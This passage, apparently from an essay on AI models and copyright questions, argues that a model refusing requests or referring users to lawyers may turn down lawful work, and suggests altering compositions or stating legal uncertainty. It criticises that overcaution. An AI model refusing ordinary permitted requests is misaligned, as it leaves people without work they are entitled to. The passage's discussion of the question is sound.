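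Referring users to a lawyer also burdens people who have no legal problem. Someone who wants a bedtime story tonight will not wait for a lawyer, and a model that refuses the request instead may be turning down lawful work.

When a model is creating the work itself, it can often avoid a disputed question by changing the facts, whereas a judge must decide the dispute as it happened. Suppose a user asks for a poster that copies another picture's composition but alters many details, a case the two precedents leave open. The model can draw a new composition and keep the whimsical drawing style. This doesn't work if the user insists on the composition or asks about a poster that already exists. The model then has to say how uncertain the law is.
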